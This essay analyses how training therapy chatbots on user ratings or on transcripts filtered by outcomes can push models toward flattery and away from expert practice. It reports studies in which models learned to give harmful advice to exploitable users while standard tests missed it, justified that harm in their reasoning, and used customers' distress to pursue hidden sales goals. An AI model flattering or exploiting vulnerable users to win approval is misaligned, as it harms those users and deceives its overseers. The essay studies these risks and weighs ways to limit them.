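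Standard tests gave little warning. Scores on two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, and one of toxic language often didn't change after training. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety data improved the scores but didn't fix the therapy model, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that it had.

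A more sensitive test keeps the user's message the same and changes only the profile. Williams and colleagues did this with a few examples, and the model's advice changed from appropriate to harmful. But a developer has to guess which details to change, and few would think to change the user's favorite color.

Reading the model's reasoning might not help either. When the researchers asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its reply, but it could reassure a supervisor.

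### How artificial the experiment was

The researchers instructed the gameable users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows what training can do if some people reward such replies, but it can't show how many real people would. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is plausible, since people like validation and often rate advice before its consequences arrive. I find that persuasive, but real ratings would be much noisier than those of two separate types of user, because the same person might like a piece of advice at first and give it a thumbs down a few days later.

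The models were also small. The harmful behavior increased after training in three versions of Google's Gemma 2 as well, but the largest of these had only 27 billion parameters. A larger model might be better at resisting harmful behavior, or at recognizing which users it could exploit. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether longer contact makes the problem worse.

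GPT-4o-mini rated the harm. For milder problems such as overspending, it counted encouragement as harmful only if its input also described the user as gullible. Tests without that description therefore probably understate the harm.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

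The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. This is the company's own early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

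The company also relied on users' approval when it decided to release the model. In a small trial, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. A trial that measures approval is a poor check on a model trained to win approval, because flattery raises the score in both the training and the trial.

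The case supports only part of the mechanism in the therapy experiment. OpenAI reported that memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly, and it did not report that the model singled out vulnerable people. An update that flatters nearly everyone is also easier to notice. OpenAI saw the problem within days, but harmful replies to 2% of users might have stayed hidden among millions of good conversations.

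OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily and to introduce more personalization, so that users could control how ChatGPT behaves. Flattery may be less effective at producing long-term satisfaction, but the model would still be learning to win approval. Settings that users choose are safer than a profile the model can use to find their weaknesses, as long as the settings don't also reveal those weaknesses.

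### What later studies changed

Later work has mostly tested parts of the mechanism separately. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly on heart reactions from real users. In live tests, a version that gave these reactions a modest weight received 9.7% more hearts, and one with three times that weight received 28% more. The chatbot became more "bubbly", and with too much weight on hearts it added affectionate goodbyes to get them. The researchers write in the introduction that helpfulness and safety were maintained, although their own offline scores for both fell.

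Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, often when they were bonding with the AI or ending a conversation warmly. Real approval can therefore come from a small, unrepresentative share of conversations, like the top sixteenth in the simulation. A 28% average increase doesn't show whether the chatbot treated some of those users differently.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, question how strongly human approval favors flattery. In three large collections of human choices between replies, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and agreement was often appropriate when they preferred it. When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points on one public site but −2.3 in the collection designed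 to capture diverse values. These results weaken the idea that people generally reward flattery, but they don't rule out the minority of flattery-rewarding users that targeting requires.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that a profile can increase inappropriate agreement without any new training on approval. Placing a matching profile before a user's message raised such agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, while somebody else's profile made little difference. The personas were synthetic and the messages were designed to tempt the model into agreeing, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. They are consistent with the results of Jain and colleagues, who point out that it is poorly understood how much each part of personalization contributes.

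Current models can also exploit a person's weakness when instructed to pursue a goal. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with a hidden sales goal that conflicted with the advice they would otherwise have given. Twelve used a customer's distress or money trouble to pursue that goal. To check that the models were responding to the weakness itself, the researchers compared each message with one that stated the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. Among the nine open-source models, disclosing financial strain raised exploitation by 10.4 points more than the opposite statement did.

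Instructions caused this behavior, so it doesn't replicate the therapy experiment. It does suggest that a current model can already exploit a vulnerable person, so training on approval would only have to reward it for doing so. Two newer GPT models showed no significant tendency to target these weaknesses. When told to sell an extra to a customer who was short of money, one of them advised against buying it.

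The division into gameable and independent users may be the least realistic part of the original experiment. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that people's susceptibility varied with how a message was framed, and that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. It concludes that vulnerability isn't necessarily a fixed trait. The 58-year-old widower might dismiss flattery in the morning but welcome it on a bad night, and a model trained on his approval could learn to tell from his messages when he would welcome it.

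## Choosing training transcripts by how clients fared

A developer can train an imitator only on good work by deleting every recorded conversation that went badly. This is still behavior cloning, but if the developer selects conversations by symptom scores or clients' ratings, those results shape the model.

Choosing training transcripts by how clients fared is common, and it is a good test of the claim that personalization at scale inevitably becomes outcome optimization. The claim is based on a shortage of experts: no team of clinicians can say which reply suits each of a thousand kinds of client, but a service with a million recorded sessions can look up what worked with similar people. Filtering the transcripts is an easy way to use those records, and Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that it already amounts to a weak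 form of training by reward.

### The reward inside the filter

Let τ stand for a whole conversation, and let R(τ) be 1 if the conversation counts as good and 0 if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning would adjust the model to raise J, the share of its own conversations that are good. The developer has only the practitioners' conversations, so Qin and Springenberg rewrite J as an average over those, with more weight on conversations that the model would produce more often than the practitioners did:

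J = average over all recorded conversations of R(τ) × p(τ) / p₀(τ).

Here p(τ) is the conversation's probability with the model as helper, and p₀(τ) is its probability with the practitioners. The client's side contributes the same factor to both, so it cancels. The formula holds only if the practitioners could have produced every conversation the model can.

The next step uses the fact that x is at least 1 + ln x for any positive number x, with equality only at x = 1. Applying this to the ratio gives

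J ≥ c × (1 + average of ln[p(τ) / p₀(τ)] over the good conversations),

where c is the share of recorded conversations that were good. Training can't change c or p₀, so it can raise the right-hand side only by raising the average of ln p(τ) over the good conversations. Behavior cloning on the filtered transcripts does exactly that, because its log loss is the same quantity with the sign reversed. It therefore raises a floor under the model's success rate.

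If the model begins as a perfect copy of the practitioners, the ratio is 1 everywhere, and the floor and the success rate both equal c. Any training that raises the floor from there must also raise the success rate. As the model diverges from the practitioners, the floor becomes a less reliable guide to the success rate.

### Ten rounds with two replies

Suppose that when a client reports a bad week, therapists offer reassurance (reply A) 80% of the time and suggest one small thing to try (reply B) the other 20%. A session counts as good if the client's symptom score is lower a month later. That happens in 40% of sessions with A and 60% of sessions with B.

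Of 100 sessions, 32 with A and 12 with B are good. A model trained on those 44 sessions uses A in 32 / 44 = 73% of cases. It succeeds 45.5% of the time, above both the therapists' 44% and the guaranteed minimum of 44.7%.

The developer then deploys the model, collects new sessions, keeps the good ones and retrains. Each round multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.4 / 0.6, or two-thirds.

| Rounds of filtering | Share of reply A | Good sessions |
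|---|---|---|
| 0 (therapists) | 80% | 44.0% |
| 1 | 73% | 45.5% |
| 5 | 35% | 53.1% |
| 10 | 6% | 58.7% |

After ten rounds, the model almost never gives the reply that therapists preferred, even though every round used ordinary imitation and no one defined an explicit reward.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their model, people pick their favorite from several outputs, and the next model trains on the picks. Over many rounds, the average reward rises to the highest level that the first model could reach, and the variation in reward vanishes. In the limit where people choose from very many outputs, t rounds have the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of weight 1/t for departing from the original model. The example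 with A and B follows the same formula if the reward for each reply is the logarithm of its success rate, so ten rounds correspond to a penalty weight of 0.1.

The loss of variety also appears in experiments on images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes an image generator that produced more and more airplanes, the most-liked class of image, as it trained on curated samples of its own output. A therapy model could similarly converge on the kind of session that scores best.

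### Reaching the same point without new clients

Training for longer on the original 44 good sessions would leave reply A at 73%. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that training without bad examples rewards a model for staying close to its data, which limits its progress until it generates new samples. That might suggest that a developer who filters only once need not worry.

Qin and Springenberg's improved method removes this limit. They give an example with two levers, where the left one pays out half the time and the right one always pays out. If the recorded player chose at random, the successful pulls include twice as many on the right as on the left, so a model that copies them still pulls the left lever a third of the time. Filtering removes the failed pulls, which would have shown that the left lever is worse. The new method gives a successful example more weight as the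 model becomes more likely to reproduce it, and the model learns to pull only the right lever.

With A and B, each such reweighting has the same effect as another round of filtering. Ten reweightings would reduce A to 6% using only the therapists' original sessions, assuming the developer had enough sessions to estimate the success rates well. The method also works on real language models. A model trained this way on 1,000 worked solutions scored 66.7% on a hard math contest, compared with 56.7% after ordinary training on the same solutions.

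### Which clients survive the filter

A session can go well because the client was easy to help. Suppose a service has transcripts of 1,900 sessions with students and 100 with older widowers, and 60% of the students' sessions and 20% of the widowers' went well. Keeping only the sessions that went well leaves 1,140 with students and 20 with widowers. The widowers' share of the training data falls from 5% to 1.7%, so filtering makes the client shift worse.

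Filtering can also favor a reply that didn't cause the client's improvement. If therapists mostly suggest something to try when a client is already recovering, those suggestions will look effective even if they do nothing. A model that can't distinguish clients who are recovering will then make such suggestions more often to everyone. The error should shrink if the developer repeats the filtering on the model's own transcripts, because the model's suggestions no longer depend on how ill the client is. Filtering human transcripts only once leaves the error uncorrected.

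Choosing only the best transcripts also leaves less data to train on. Qin and Springenberg tested the effect of this on a simulated robot doing kitchen tasks. A model trained on a full set of successful demonstrations scored 62.5, while one trained only on the top 5% scored 28.9. A model trained first on a broader set of demonstrations and then on the top 5% scored 45.6. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) reports a similar benefit from training agents for the video game StarCraft II to imitate all players first and then only the best games. A counseling service could likewise train a model on sessions from all its therapists, then briefly on the best sessions.

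### Results can enter elsewhere

A developer can select by results without filtering individual sessions, for example by copying only the top-rated practitioners. This filter is less strict because it keeps those practitioners' bad sessions, but it favors therapists who have easy caseloads as well as those who are skillful.

Testing prompts on users has a similar effect. A company that compares two versions of its prompt every month and keeps the one with better scores makes 12 choices a year, which amounts to selecting one of 4,096 possible sequences of choices. Keeping the user features that raise scores, as in the Eedi example, adds more choices.

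Some of these scores measure business results. Talkspace, a company that connects clients with therapists online, uses AI to make short podcasts with personal tips after a session. Clients who listen are 30% more likely to book their next session, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Millions turn to AI chatbots for mental health advice*. Committed clients may be more likely both to listen and to book. If the company kept or expanded the podcasts because of that figure, it would be selecting its AI's output by repeat bookings.

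Hindustan Times' *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It* reports that the US Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation planned a pilot for July 2026 that would pay providers, including companies with mental health chatbots, at rates tied to health outcomes. A company paid this way has a reason to choose product changes by how clients fare, even if it never trains a model on outcome scores.

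### What the makers of Ash and Tee say

Slingshot AI, a New York startup, launched the chatbot Ash in July 2025. In *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that Ash was first trained on over 100,000 hours of anonymized transcripts from US behavioral health services, then fine-tuned on clinicians' annotations. Hull works for Slingshot.

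Slingshot AI's announcement, *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*, also describes a final phase of reinforcement learning that draws on "both immediate and longer-term signals". *Training Ash, Slingshot AI’s foundation LLM for psychology*, a promotional case study by Nebius, which supplied the computing power, lists the signals. A reward model, which Slingshot trained on thousands of comparisons written by clinical experts, has the most weight. Another language model also judges the replies. The remaining signals come from users and include their ratings, the language they use and whether they return to the app.

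By these accounts, Ash's developers first trained it by imitation, then partly on its effect on users. The larger weight given to experts may limit flattery, but Nebius doesn't give the numbers. Returning to the app is an ambiguous signal, since a client may come back because Ash helps or because she feels no better and has nobody else to talk to. A client who has recovered may stop using the app.

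Slingshot AI told the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, in a slide presentation that Ash discourages extensive use. In one example, Ash suggests rest to a user who wants to keep chatting at 3 a.m. This aim is in tension with the reward for returning. The two are compatible if people come back often for short conversations, but training on returns still favors replies that bring people back.

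Hull and colleagues followed 305 users of Ash and found that those who used it more improved more. The study had no control group, and people who feel better may keep using an app for that reason, so the finding doesn't show that rewarding engagement would help users. Depression scores fell by 0.80 standard deviations on average, but the researchers classified 147 users (48%) as non-responders. A model rewarded for keeping its satisfied users could improve average scores without helping the non-responders.

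Talkspace launched its chatbot Tee in June 2026 and told Hindustan Times that it had trained Tee partly on text messages between its therapists and clients. In a profile of the company, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce gives a total of about 450 million pieces of data, including diagnoses, treatment goals and appointment notes, and reports that clinicians tested and trained the model. In Fierce Healthcare's *Talkspace boosts AI investments, plans to build out behavioral health LLMs*, Talkspace presents 12 years of therapy interactions as its advantage over makers of general models.

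None of these statements mentions choosing conversations by how clients fared. Talkspace could do this, since it has collected depression questionnaires from many clients, but there is no public evidence that it has done so. The company insists that Tee is a guide, not a therapist.

### Does personalization have to end in outcome optimization?

The argument that selection by outcome is inevitable rests on the assumption that a developer who measures results will keep whatever did better. Not measuring would be irresponsible, so a developer could avoid selection only by ignoring the measurements. In Tom's Guide's *'Raising the standard'*, Monika Dargis, Talkspace's head of clinical operations, was asked how people will judge AI in mental health care. She said we should first look at whether it can "move the needle" on existing measures, including patient outcomes. A company that judges its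 product this way will presumably keep the versions that improve those measures.

Selection by outcomes can happen before a model is trained. The manuals behind Therabot's dialogues had already been through trials, so outcomes had helped determine what the model would imitate. A helping system whose methods were never selected by outcomes at any stage would be hard to find and probably not worth using.

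But not all such systems optimize for outcomes to the same degree. Much depends on the number of filtering rounds, since one round left reply A at 73% and ten left it at 6%. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on AI agents, notes that limiting the rounds is the only thing in this kind of training that keeps the model near its starting point.

The effect of selection also depends on how many conversations a developer keeps in each round. If the developer keeps a share c, no conversation can become more than 1/c times as likely in one round. Keeping the top sixteenth, the share that counted as a thumbs up in the simulated therapy experiment, allows a 16-fold increase. Deleting only the worst 5% allows an increase of about 5%, but still removes any reply that always leads to an outcome in that 5%. A service can therefore use outcomes to remove harmful replies without strongly favoring the replies that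 score highest.

Adding the experts' original transcripts back in limits the drift further. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model then stays within a bounded distance of the original data. In the example, if half the training data in every round comes from the therapists' unfiltered sessions, reply A never falls below 71%. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* found that a small amount of real data couldn't counteract people who deliberately distorted the selection.

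A developer can also penalize the model directly for departing from its starting point. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, added such a penalty to a training method that, like Qin and Springenberg's, gives more weight to examples the model already favors. Without the penalty, the method lowered a model's average score on medical exam questions from 31.4% to 29.2%. With the penalty, the score rose to 42.0%. However, adding the penalty to ordinary fine-tuning erased a two-point gain. These were tests of knowledge, so they show that the penalty can stabilize training but not that it would prevent manipulation.

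All of these limits are easy to record. A company could publish how many rounds it ran, what share of conversations it kept, how many prompts it compared and which outcome it used. Outsiders could then tell light filtering from years of optimizing for a score.

### The choice of outcome

Suppose the service with replies A and B counts a session as good if the client opens the app again the next day, and 60% of clients do so after reassurance and 40% after a suggestion. With the same therapists, transcripts and training method as before, ten rounds of filtering now raise reassurance from 80% to 99.6%, whereas selecting by clients' symptoms a month later reduced it to 6%.

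Outcomes that are hard to improve through flattery, such as symptoms a month later, are scarcer and harder to trace to a particular reply. Companies will be tempted to use ratings and return visits instead because these are available within hours. Ratings may also become less reliable over many rounds of training, because users may change along with the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyzes this case mathematically and warns that preferences can drift while the outputs lose diversity. For example, clients who have only used a reassuring chatbot may come to rate reassurance as good therapy.

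### What it costs to ignore outcomes

Refusing to use outcomes also harms people. If B really is better, a model that copies the therapists faithfully gets a good result in 44% of sessions, whereas always using B would get one in 60%. For every hundred clients, 16 would miss an improvement because the model copied the therapists' habit.

Text-based counseling varies in quality and results, according to Fierce Healthcare's report on a study of Talkspace messages, and plain behavior cloning copies the weak work along with the good. Research on fidelity suggests that some prescribed techniques may also do little for clients. In Slingshot's announcement, Derrick Hull argues for Ash on the grounds that it combines real therapy conversations with an understanding of "what actually helps people change". That is a sound reason to look at outcomes, although ratings and return visits are weak evidence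 of change.

A less risky way to use outcomes is to test replies in trials, as researchers do with treatment manuals. A trial compares a few treatments that clinicians can read and criticize, while filtering selects among every wording the model might produce, including ones that work for reasons nobody has noticed. The service with replies A and B could run a randomized trial of them. If clients given B fared better, clinicians could examine why and, if they were satisfied, write B into new dialogues for the model to imitate.
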